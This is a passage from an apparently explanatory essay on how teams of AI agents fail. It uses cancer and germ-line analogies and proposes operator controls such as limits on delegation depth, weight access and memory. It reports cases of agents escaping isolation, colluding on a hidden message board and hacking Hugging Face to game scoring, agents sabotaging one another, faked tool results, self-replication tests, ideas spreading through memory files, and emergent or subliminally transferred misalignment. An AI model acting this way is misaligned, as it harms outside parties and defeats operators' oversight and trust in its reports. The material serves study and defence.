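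Shen and colleagues state that simple review-based fixes don't close the gap. Their evidence comes from reviews that the software teams already carried out, and they report no results from an experiment that added reviewers. Reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. One agent that had written a balanced ranking method approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation. The researchers suggest that having a reviewer may even make the other agents less careful, since each can assume that ethics is someone else's job. A reviewer that knows only its own part of the task also can't notice that a constraint from the original request has gone missing.

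Teams scored closer to single agents on ethics when the newer Opus 4.5 replaced Opus 4.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' shortfall fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. In the news task, single agents and teams both improved by about 0.21, so the gap stayed at 0.14. With GPT-4.1, teams and single agents had similar scores, mostly because the single agents also scored poorly. Better training can therefore fix the problem in some tasks but not others, so an operator has to test the whole team.

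These teams don't resemble cancer much. They served their clients' business goals better than single agents did, and no member prospered at the team's expense. The harm fell on people outside the team, such as borrowers. Whether a team failed therefore depends on whose aims count. A client who wants only profit would see no failure, but Anthropic would, because it trained the model to avoid such harm.

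Copying the ethical constraints into every agent's instructions and changing nothing else would show how much of the gap comes from lost information.

### Agents told to defect

Researchers can deliberately give an agent a bad goal to see how it affects the team. Shen and colleagues tested this across 90 versions of the consultancy, which varied in size, structure and who could email whom. In some versions, they told a share of the agents to ignore ethics.

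The team's layout and email connections made little difference, but the agents' instructions made much more. Teams with a larger share of ordinary agents wrote more ethical proposals with lower business scores. For any mixed team, some other team did at least as well on both business and ethics, and better on one. Adding a few agents with bad instructions made proposals less ethical without a matching gain for the client.

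This counts against Lyons and colleagues' view that connection matters and matching values don't, but not decisively, because an email is a much weaker link than the shared stress they have in mind.

Explicit instructions to behave unethically also affected single agents and teams differently. Single copies of Opus 4.1 refused more often when told to ignore ethics than when they faced a tempting task without that instruction. Teams given the same instructions tended to produce even less ethical proposals. Testing one agent with a harmful instruction can therefore give false reassurance about a team.

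Agents can also come into conflict by following their instructions. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which several agents shared a codebase but had different instructions about which programming language to convert it to. They often tried to stop one another, and some escalated to sabotage with malicious software. Whoever wrote the instructions caused this conflict, though it looks like defection because each agent pursued its own aim at the others' expense. It is more like the conflict between maternal and paternal genes than like cancer, because the opposing aims were there from the start. An operator could accidentally create such a conflict by changing a plan halfway through and updating only some of the subagents.

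Experiments of this kind show how much damage a bad instruction can do, but not how often agents acquire bad aims on their own.

### Agents that were meant to work alone

In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and they ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible,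 and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

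Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents wanted to make failed tasks look successful, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would check how they had reached their answers, so this part of their effort gained them nothing.

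The incident fits the definition of collusion, but it began with individual agents misbehaving. Anderson points out that agents usually found the board while they were already looking for ways to cheat. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the system's designers didn't intend. Wijk and colleagues think contact then let the group achieve things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Contact also drew agents into the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, over 90% joined, though many recognised that it was unethical or outside their task.

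OpenAI had already cut off contact between agents once by accident. In early July, staff dealing with a security problem rebuilt part of the company's systems, which erased an earlier message board whose significance they hadn't understood. After the tests resumed, the agents found another channel within about a day.

Changing the incentive might have helped earlier, because an agent that can earn credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible has less reason to cheat. OpenAI now plans to reward such reports in training. In a later test, the models' tendency to break into surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. That test changed several things at once, so it can't show whether better instructions alone would have been enough.

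OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work in teams. The behaviour became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Training two otherwise identical models, one with team tasks and one without, would be a much better test. Anderson also reports that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, so the problem isn't confined to one company.

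Of all these cases, this one most resembles tumour cells that help one another at the body's expense. But some agents seem to have acted more like healthy cells, risking or giving up their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Others recruited agents with little computing budget left, and sometimes pressured those that hesitated. One agent was reluctant to lose its remaining budget, but appears to have gone ahead because the information would help many others.

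The group also divided up its work, appointed coordinators and made rules for holding or vetoing an action. In these respects it was more like a new body than a tumour. Softmax hopes that groups of agents will learn to act as larger agents. This group partly did so, but for an aim that its operator would have rejected.

The agents miscoordinated as well. They overwrote one another's work, ignored requests to pause and made decisions before others had time to object. One allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and then went ahead. An operator who noticed only the confusion would have given the agents better information, which would have made this group more dangerous.

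Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. From the evidence public at the time, Anderson knew of none that had tried to report the others. Similarly, agents in Avalon's training continued to recognise wrongdoing but reported it to outsiders less often. An operator therefore can't assume that a subagent that refuses to take part will also report the others.

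The investigators' evidence has limits. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the reading. About 5% of the agents involved were copies of the same model. About 7% of the transcripts also contained faked results from the agents' tools. The investigators found only small tests, but they might have missed subtler fakes. To diagnose a failure like this, an operator needs records that the agents can't alter.

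### When one remedy causes another failure

A remedy for one kind of failure can make another more likely. Training agents to help one another should reduce the withholding seen in o3, but agents that readily adopt their peers' goals are also easier to draw into a collective attack. Extra message channels help honest agents share what they know but also give colluding agents more places to plan.

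Training agents to resist manipulation may itself contribute to bad behaviour. Anderson describes Claude models that lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to protect the models from hostile agents, and partly to training for business tasks. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which the company trained without either.

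Incentives can also make agents share too much. When Yadav and colleagues paid agents to share, copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro sent about 126 pieces of information for every 100 requests. This did no harm in a game where messages were free and duplicates earned nothing, but in a real team, unrequested reports would fill the other agents' contexts. After introducing any remedy, an operator should therefore measure all three kinds of failure, including the two it wasn't meant to address.

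### A diagnostic procedure

The operator should first stop the team, save its records where the agents can't reach them, and recreate the starting conditions in an isolated copy of the system. The operator should then test whether each subagent can do its job by giving it everything it needs and having software play the other agents' roles correctly. A subagent that still fails needs a better model or an easier job.

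If every subagent can do its part, the operator can rerun the whole task with one change at a time.

| Change | What to keep the same | If failures fall sharply | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the full request, its constraints and the other agents' findings in every context | Scoring and message channels | Miscoordination is likely | Rewrite the handovers so that each one includes the constraints |
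| Score the result of the whole task, or pay for the missing help | Information and message channels | Defection is likely | Change the scoring, and replace the subagent if that fails |
| Block contact that the task doesn't require | Information and scoring | Collusion is likely | Keep the channels closed and check for new ones |

The second test needs a control, because an agent also learns from a bonus what the operator cares about. One group of runs could include a sentence stating that sharing is important, and another the same sentence and a bonus. If both groups improve equally, the sentence caused the improvement and the agents had lacked information. Only an additional improvement from the bonus suggests defection.

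The third test can also mislead, because agents that confuse one another may do better apart even if they all share the operator's goals. The operator should therefore read the agents' messages to see whether they were working towards something the operator had ruled out. Messages that mostly contain misunderstandings suggest miscoordination.

Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so a handful of reruns isn't enough to show whether a change reduced failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 30% to 10%, an operator needs about 60 runs with the change and 60 without it. Detecting a fall from 30% to 20% takes nearly 300 of each.

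Some failures have two causes, and removing only one may help little. Suppose the web-shop team releases a security hole in 30% of runs. Better information reduces this to 25% and a new scoring rule reduces it to 27%, but the two together reduce it to 3%. The subagents didn't know about the holes and had no reason to report them. An operator who tried each change only separately might have discarded both, so testing them together is worthwhile before giving up on either.

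Reruns help little with rare, serious failures. If agents break into another company's systems once in 10,000 runs, 60 reruns will almost certainly not reproduce the failure. The operator should close every unauthorised channel immediately and investigate afterwards. If the agents then open a new channel despite a clear instruction not to, a misunderstanding becomes much less likely, and the operator should keep them stopped.

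## Denying subagents the power to copy themselves or change their weights

Stopping a faulty subagent solves the problem only if nothing it left behind keeps causing trouble. In the body, only the germ line passes genes to children, so a faulty cell outside it may multiply, but its descendants die with the body. An operator could impose a similar limit on subagents by letting them do their tasks but not copy themselves or shape later agents.

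### Why cancers die with the body

Suppose a mutation lets one gut cell leave a billion descendants. Separating the germ line from the soma does nothing to prevent this, but the gain ends when the person dies, which is why Howe and colleagues describe cancers as "short-sighted" cheats. Cancer has to start again in each new body, with at most a few decades to evolve. Tumours adapt in simple ways, for example by getting better at spreading, but selection on them is too brief to produce anything as complex as an eye. The body's defences have had far longer to improve, because the germ line carries them from one generation to the next.

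A few cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams escape this limit by spreading from one animal to another, so they outlive the animal in which they began. Howe and colleagues report that these cancers have adaptations for avoiding their hosts' defences, as one would expect when selection has more time to work.

The separation also has to come early, because a mutation that arises before it can still end up in the eggs or sperm. The roundworm *C. elegans* sets its germ line aside after only four cell divisions. Howe and colleagues note in their later study that if researchers remove those cells, the worm develops normally but has no eggs or sperm. The rest of the body evidently doesn't need the power to reproduce to do its work.

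In the alga *Volvox carteri*, the separation between body cells and reproductive cells depends on a single gene. *The Genetics of Fitness Reorganization during the Transition to Multicellularity* (Grochau-Wright, Nedelcu and Michod, 2023) describes an individual as having 1,000 to 2,000 small body cells and up to 16 large reproductive ones. Embryonic cells that end up less than 0.008 millimetres across switch on a gene called *regA*, which keeps them from becoming reproductive. In mutants with a disabled *regA*, the swimming body cells turn reproductive, which harms the whole colony.

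Nedelcu and May think this reliance on one gene endangers the colony's stability. Human cells have more layers of protection. A human connective-tissue cell turns cancerous only after six signalling pathways are disrupted, compared with two for the same kind of cell in mice. Relying on a single setting to stop subagents from copying themselves is more like *Volvox*'s reliance on one gene than the layered protection in human cells.

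Many organisms manage without strictly separating germ cells from body cells. Plants set their germ cells aside late, so a mutation in a growing shoot can reach the seeds. Rigid walls hold plant cells in place, which may explain why plants don't get malignant tumours. Trees may even benefit from passing on these mutations, for instance when one makes a branch resistant to the animals that eat it. Planarian flatworms that reproduce only by splitting also do well, but Howe and colleagues report that their mitochondrial DNA varies more than that of sexual ones, which gives selection inside the body more variation to act on.

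### Five separate permissions

A dividing cell copies its genome and so passes on most of what its descendants need. An agent's powers are easier to separate. It can start other agents without copying or changing any weights, and without starting any agents, it can write a note that changes how later ones behave. An operator can therefore grant or deny each power individually.

| Permission | What denying it prevents | What denying it costs |
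|---|---|---|
| Starting further subagents | Runaway growth in the number of agents, and long chains of delegation | A subagent with a large job has to do all of it or hand part of it back |
| Copying weights | Copies that run where the operator can't stop them | Very little, since few tasks require it |
| Updating weights | A new fault that every later copy shares | The model can't build lasting skills from its work |
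| Writing to memory or prompts that later agents read | False notes and planted instructions that outlast the agent | Later agents repeat work, such as finding where the web shop stores its passwords |
| Producing data for training later models | Hidden traits that pass from one model to the next | Developers lose a cheap source of training data |

Starting subagents is most like ordinary cell division in the soma, because the new agents normally stop running when the task ends. Copied weights, updated weights, notes and training data can all outlast the task, so they are closer to a germ line.

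In the body, the separation keeps selection from refining cheaters over generations. Denying these permissions to a subagent works somewhat differently, because a subagent usually gains nothing from being copied. Losing the permissions also doesn't remove a harmful aim it already has. The operator mainly gains a time limit on the subagent's influence. A subagent that leaves nothing behind for its successors can still delete the customer database on its first turn.

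### How quickly subagents multiply

Suppose every agent may start three others. The orchestrator starts 3 subagents, which start 9, which start 27, which start 81. Four levels down there are 81 agents at the last level, and the total is

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121.

Two thirds of these agents are four handovers away from the original request. If each handover has a 10% chance of dropping a constraint, such as "don't email customers", about 34% of the agents at the last level won't receive it (1 − 0.9⁴). A bad instruction to one first-level subagent can also reach the 39 agents below it.

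With a depth limit of one, the orchestrator can start three subagents but they can't start any, which makes four agents in all. Each subagent has only a 10% chance of missing the constraint, and one that receives a bad instruction can't delegate it further. However, the orchestrator can start three more subagents each time a group finishes. The depth limit doesn't restrict the total number of agents, so the operator also needs a cap on that number or on spending.

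One drawback of the flat team is that a reviewer can't start a separate checker for each possible bug it finds. If it finds 12, it has to send them all to the orchestrator, whose context then fills with the kind of detail that subagents are supposed to keep out of it.

Products differ a lot in their defaults. OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the Codex documentation, gives a default depth of one and allows six agent threads at a time. It warns that a greater depth can turn broad instructions into "repeated fan-out". Codex originally started subagents only when the user asked. A later mode lets it start them unprompted within the same limits, according to *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026).

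Claude Code allows three layers of subagents by default. If each agent started three others, there would be 40 agents including the orchestrator, though normally only 20 subagents can run at once. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* lists a default depth of five for the open-source agent program, with up to five active children per agent. If every agent used its full allowance, there would be 3,905 subagents, although OpenClaw's other caps should keep them from all running at once.

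Claude Code and OpenClaw enforce the depth limit by not giving agents at the lowest level the tool for starting subagents. This is more reliable than telling them not to start any, but gaps remain. Anthropic says that a resumed subagent counts toward the limit of 20 running at once but isn't checked against it, so the total can exceed 20. A subagent with command-line access might also launch a new agent session as an ordinary program, which the depth limit may not cover.

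Defaults also change. Claude Code's subagents couldn't start others until June 2026, and claudefa.st's *nested subagents* pointed out that after the feature shipped, the official documentation still said they couldn't. An operator can check the limit directly by telling a subagent at the lowest permitted level to start another.

### Copying and updating weights

In Claude Code and Codex, the model normally runs on a company's servers. A subagent sends text there and gets text back, so it never handles the weights. None of the tools that Anthropic lists for subagents is for copying or changing weights.

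If a model with downloadable weights runs on the operator's own computer, its weights are ordinary files, and an agent with a command line might copy them or run a training program on them. Withholding special tools for copying or training does little to prevent this. The operator needs to store the weights where the agent's account can't read them and limit how much data the agent can send out.

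An agent self-replicates when it obtains its own weights and starts another running copy without human help. Researchers often test the steps separately, because a model that fails at one may do well at the rest. In controlled tests, some models with access to their weights have started working copies of themselves. These tests usually ask the model to replicate, so they measure its ability to do so rather than whether it would try unprompted. Many also leave out the defences that a company would have around its weights. Still, it is safer for an operator to keep the weights out of a capable model's reach than to count on the model being unable to replicate.

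Updating the weights resembles a germ-line mutation, since every later copy inherits the change. But forbidding all updates would prevent the model from improving through its work. A compromise is to let subagents suggest training examples while a separate process trains a new version and tests it before anyone uses it. Subagents can influence the next version this way without controlling when it replaces the old one.

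### Memory as inheritance

Few subagents can access their own weights, but many can write files that later agents read. In Claude Code, a subagent keeps no memory between sessions unless the operator turns memory on. Every later run then starts with up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory file in its instructions. Anthropic notes that this setting also enables the tools for writing and editing files, so an operator should check how it affects a reviewer subagent that is only supposed to read files.

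Even with memory turned off, a Claude Code subagent can rewrite its successors' instructions if it can edit the project's instruction files or the files that define subagents. Most subagents load the instruction files, and Claude Code usually picks up changes to the definition files within seconds.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested how far an idea can spread this way. Six agents shared a coding project for 30 turns each. The researchers prompted one agent to hold and spread an ideology, and allowed it only to message the others. Before the end, they warned the agents that their contexts were about to be erased and gave them a last chance to write in their memory files. They counted an agent as infected only if its file clearly promoted the ideology.

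Among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a harmless enthusiasm for whales spread so well that the agents started a project to preserve whale sounds and recorded it in their memories. Harmful ideas spread less readily. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among copies of Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the infected agent could reach only one other agent and relied on it to pass the idea on, the idea usually spread no further.

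Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved these prompts by keeping those that spread best, so the results show what a determined attacker could do more than how often such ideas arise by accident. The experiment also shows why notes that outlast a task deserve attention, since an idea that survives its host can keep adapting, as a transmissible cancer does.

A short warning in their instructions made the agents almost immune to missionary prompts, but it might do little against an ordinary false note such as "the payment tests always fail, so ignore them".

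An operator who wants subagents to pass on what they learn can confine each one to its own copy of the project, much as plants hold their cells in place. Subagents only propose notes, which must pass a separate check. Every note should record which subagent wrote it, so that if a subagent turns out to be faulty, the operator can delete all its notes and keep the rest.

### Traits hidden in training data

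A subagent with no lasting memory still produces text, and developers often train new models on text from older ones. This training can pass on an older model's traits even when the text doesn't mention them, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) follow the design of the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They tell a "teacher" model that it loves wolves, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep 10,000 answers that contain only such numbers. They then train a fresh copy of the model, the "student", on these answers without telling it about wolves, and ask it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, 100 times each. In one version of the experiment, wolves come up in 50.4% of the student's answers, against a baseline of 8.9%.

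*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling a model to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly affects the numbers it picks. A student model that learns to imitate those numbers acquires much of the same shift, and with it the preference. When the researchers reversed the shift in the student, over half of the effect disappeared. Different models represent concepts differently, so the hidden signal should pass best between copies of one model. A team whose successor starts from the same weights is therefore especially exposed to this kind of transfer.

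Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation, and the 50.4% fell to about 13% when the test left out the instructions used in training.

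Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found subliminal learning when they trained all the weights of a very small model. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, though the effect was much weaker. When student and teacher came from the same model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than every comparison student, and the median gain among those 97% was 35 percentage points. When student and teacher had different designs, 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Training a student on a different model's output therefore seems to reduce the risk without removing it.

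With agents, the concern is that harmful habits might pass from teacher to student, as a favourite animal can. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete things when it could have archived or suspended them. The teacher then produced 400 records of safe tasks, such as listing files. The researchers removed every record that named a deletion tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "erase", and trained students on the rest. On 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the students chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

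In a further test, the agents could look around before acting, and their actions took effect in a simulated system. The students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because three training runs of the same experiment gave rates from 8.8% to 59.8%. The filter may also have contributed. It kept between 64 and 245 of the biased teacher's 400 records but nearly all of the comparison teachers' records. Dang and colleagues warn that such a filter can leave a pattern across the whole dataset that nobody would see by reading the records one at a time. Records of file handling are much closer in subject to deletion than numbers are to wolves, so this may not be the same hidden channel.

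Whatever the mechanism, cleaning up a faulty agent's output is a poor defence. It is safer to record which model and agent produced each training example, and to leave out everything from an agent with a known fault. Developers also need to test the new model for more than the known fault, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models often pick up related traits. When an operator uses someone else's model, the provider's terms determine whether the provider trains on the agents' work. None of Claude Code's subagent settings controls this.

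AI also now writes much of the code that companies use to build new models. An agent that can't update any weights may still change the next model by editing the program that selects training examples or grades answers. Developers can require people to review every change to the programs that filter data, grade answers and run safety tests. This slows research, and agents may still be free to edit the shared code that those programs rely on.

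## Giving each subagent one narrow role

A subagent that can't copy itself or change any weights can still do a lot of damage within one task. Most cells are also limited to one kind of work and can't easily switch to another. Operators can narrow subagents' roles too, using anything from a line in a prompt to changes to the model itself.

### How a cell commits to one job

In terminal differentiation, a cell makes a lasting commitment to one specialised role and usually loses the ability to divide. The cell keeps nearly all its genes but stops using many of them. In a future muscle cell, proteins called transcription factors switch on the genes that muscle needs, and keep one another switched on. The cell winds much of its other DNA tightly around proteins and attaches chemical tags to it, which keeps away the machinery that reads genes. A typical human cell uses roughly half of its 20,000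 or so protein-coding genes, mostly for upkeep that every cell needs.

Specialised structures also make it hard for a cell to divide. A muscle fibre is full of filaments, and a neuron can have an extension a metre long, so neither splits neatly in two. These cells shut down the genes that drive division. Human red blood cells expel their nucleus, so they have no genome to copy.

Tissues that wear out quickly limit the build-up of mutations by relying on a few stem cells. Most cells in the lining of the gut last only days, so a mutation in one of them usually disappears with it. The stem cells stay, but they don't need to divide often. If a stem cell made a million gut cells one at a time, it would have to copy its genome a million times. If each of its daughters instead divides ten times before maturing, every stem-cell division yields 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, so the stem cell needs only about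 a thousand divisions.

In a team of agents, the orchestrator is the long-lived part. An operator can protect it in a similar way by having short-lived subagents read web pages and other untrusted text, though the summaries they send back can still contain errors.

A cell's specialisation can be reversed. In 2006, Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka added four genes for transcription factors to mouse connective-tissue cells, and a small fraction turned into stem cells that could form many kinds of tissue. One of the four, *c-Myc*, also drives many cancers. Tumour cells can lose their specialised form too. Aktipis and colleagues describe dark patches on brittle stars, relatives of starfish, in which some of the pigment cells looked embryonic and divided rapidly, although biologists have disputed whether the patches were tumours.

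### Four ways to narrow a subagent

Describing a role in the prompt is the weakest way to give a subagent one. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini data-analysis tasks and told it that it was a data scientist, a researcher, an analyst or an engineer. These job titles made almost no difference. On one task, the model scored about 42 out of 100 with any of them or with none. When the researchers gave it an expert's procedure, it scored 96 without a title and 100 with one. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, but a role prompt should probably still explain how to do the job.

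Even a well-written prompt doesn't remove any of a subagent's abilities. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project in which an orchestrator gave each subagent a role, background notes, a model and a set of files to edit. Subagents working in parallel had separate files, but only by convention, so nothing stopped one from editing another's files.

Restricting tools and data is stronger, because the surrounding software blocks whatever the subagent isn't allowed to do. The web-shop reviewer can't change the code if it has no tool for editing files. Having fewer tools can also reduce distractions. When Orogat and colleagues added a tool that described the dataset, the best score on one task rose from 37 to 79, but on another task one version of the agent fell from 35 to 19 because the description led it to focus on the wrong features.

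A narrow toolset also makes an agent's instructions easier to improve. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes an agent that could only search company filings. Its prompt evolved to include precise checks, such as whether a figure came from the right fiscal year and covered the whole company or just one segment. The prompt for an agent with every tool had to cover all of them.

An operator can also use a small model trained for one job. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that agents mostly make simple, repetitive requests that don't need a large general model. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, the 2025 paper also estimates that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the large-model calls in three agent frameworks, and that a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. *Exstill* also cites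 a model with 8 billion weights that was trained to choose among thousands of software tools and beat a model with 402 billion at that task.

Much of the saving, however, comes from using a smaller model, which doesn't need special training. In *Delegent* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol led coding tasks and passed easy parts to Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller general model. The bill for the large model fell to a third of what it had been, with no loss in tasks solved. A small model isn't necessarily narrow, and one trained for a single job may keep many of its earlier abilities.

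The strongest way to limit a subagent to one role is to remove unwanted abilities from its weights, which researchers call unlearning. It is hard to tell whether unlearning has removed an ability or the model has only stopped showing it. Yamanaka's factors could return specialized mouse cells to a stem-cell-like state because the cells still had the genes for every other cell type. A developer can run a similar test by briefly training the altered model on a few related examples. If the ability returns much faster than a model that never had it could learn it, the weights probably still contained most of it.

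A general model given a narrow role is more like a stem cell responding to signals than a neuron, because its role is easier to change. A neuron has the genes for other jobs but needs an unusual intervention to use them, whereas a prompted subagent may switch jobs after one more sentence is added to its context. Tool restrictions therefore matter even when the role is clear, because they limit what the subagent can do with its abilities.

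### Drexler's case for narrow services

The best-known argument for building AI out of narrow parts is the engineer Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal, "Comprehensive AI Services", which predates today's agents. He proposed that many systems, each with a bounded task, would together provide the abilities that people expected from a single superintelligent agent. Some of these services would develop new ones, so progress wouldn't require one system with long-term goals of its own.

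A narrow role can make an AI system safer. A translation system, for example, needs no plans beyond the document it is translating. When it finishes, people or other systems can check the result. If it fails, its operator can replace it without rebuilding everything else. Bodies get a similar benefit from specialised cells, since losing one skin cell hardly matters.

In practice, though, the cheapest way to get a translation service is now often to ask a general model for a translation. The same model can write code or give legal advice, so many of today's services have a narrow interface with broad abilities behind it. People can still check each result, which keeps some of the benefit of narrow services, but the safety of the service depends on the model following its role.

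Someone also has to review the whole plan, because narrow tasks that may look ordinary separately can be harmful together. For example, a fraud could be split so that one subagent lists a bank's customers over 70, another writes an urgent message about an expiring account, and a third sends it. Honest teams can have a milder version of this problem. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, agents with narrow jobs carried on without raising ethical concerns.

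Having people supply this oversight and decide how to combine the services, as a defender of Drexler might suggest, is harder when an orchestrator makes hundreds of such decisions an hour. An orchestrator that pursues a goal by calling narrow services is also an agent, so the proposal moves much of the risk to whatever connects the services.

### Specialists and generalists on the same tasks

Narrow roles don't clearly improve the work. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested them on 166 office tasks in *MS-Eval*. A main agent could call on either general subagents, such as an "explorer" and a "coder", or six specialists, such as a financial-market analyst and a report builder. All ran on the same DeepSeek model. The researchers had judged in advance that 89 of the tasks called for subagents.

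| | General subagents | Specialised subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the main agent delegated | 49 | 118 |
| Missed delegation, among 89 tasks that called for it | 53% | 17% |
| Needless delegation, among the other 77 tasks | 9% | 57% |
| Match with the researchers' ideal plan | 27% | 47% |
| Average benefit over a single agent (50% means no difference) | 42.9% | 43.8% |
| Overall quality index | 11.6% | 20.8% |

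The index multiplies the match by the average benefit, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the main agent delegating more like the researchers would have. The specialists' descriptions may simply have made it clearer which one to call. On the tasks where the main agent called specialists, it succeeded about as often as a single agent did, but its successes cost about twice as much.

Results varied across eight models. With specialists available, Kimi K3's success rate rose by about 10 percentage points and its cost fell by $0.40 a task. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 did worse with specialists than alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol called subagents in 93.5% of the tasks that didn't need them.

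*Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Removing the specialists from its system lowered the score on difficult science questions from 62.8% to 57.4% and raised the cost from $0.88 to $2.26. But the researchers had designed the system around specialists, so removing them doesn't show how well a system designed for general agents would do. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with teams that had the same thinking budget, including some teams with specialised roles. The single agents did better on questions that required several linked steps.

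Training a model on one subject also helps less than one might expect. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a general Llama model with two related models of the same size, one trained further for physics and the other for chemistry. The general model did better in every area of science tested, especially physics and chemistry. On the medical benchmark *LiveMedBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of the best specialised medical model. Size explains part of that gap, since one medical model with 27 billion weights roughly matched the general Gemini 2.5 Flash, both scoring about 6%.

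Specialists still do better on jobs that involve unusual data. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave general agents access to four published scientific models. Three did better than the general model alone, at estimating galaxies' redshift from images, predicting how RNA folds and finding the DNA regions that switch genes on. The general model had overtaken the fourth, which answered astronomy questions. General models are trained on a great deal of text about astronomy but on few examples of turning a galaxy image into a redshift.

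This suggests specialising by task more than by subject. An operator can also have a general agent run the specialised model as a tool, as Wiedmann and colleagues did. Access to good data can matter as much as training. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), expert raters ranked OpenEvidence, a tool that draws on medical literature, above the other systems. This seems to conflict with the medical benchmark, unless access to the literature explains the result.

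### When narrow training has broad effects

Training a model for one job can change how it behaves in others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice that users electrocute themselves and arguments for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

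Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked the models 44 questions and counted answers that showed malice or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than obvious ones, so a developer who only skims the training data may miss the more harmful errors.

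Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. The model had no bad examples to copy, so the reward alone was enough to bring out the behaviour. They traced much of the misalignment to one pattern of internal activity, which they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models better behaved. Further training on 200 examples of good answers removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

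The effect varies a lot between models and training methods. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed bad advice with an equal amount of ordinary conversation, and only one of six models became clearly misaligned, at 18%.

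Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made the widest comparison, training eight models on each of 13 narrow datasets. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out questions from the subject of the training. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before training and *r*′ the rate afterwards, they measured the change as

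(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

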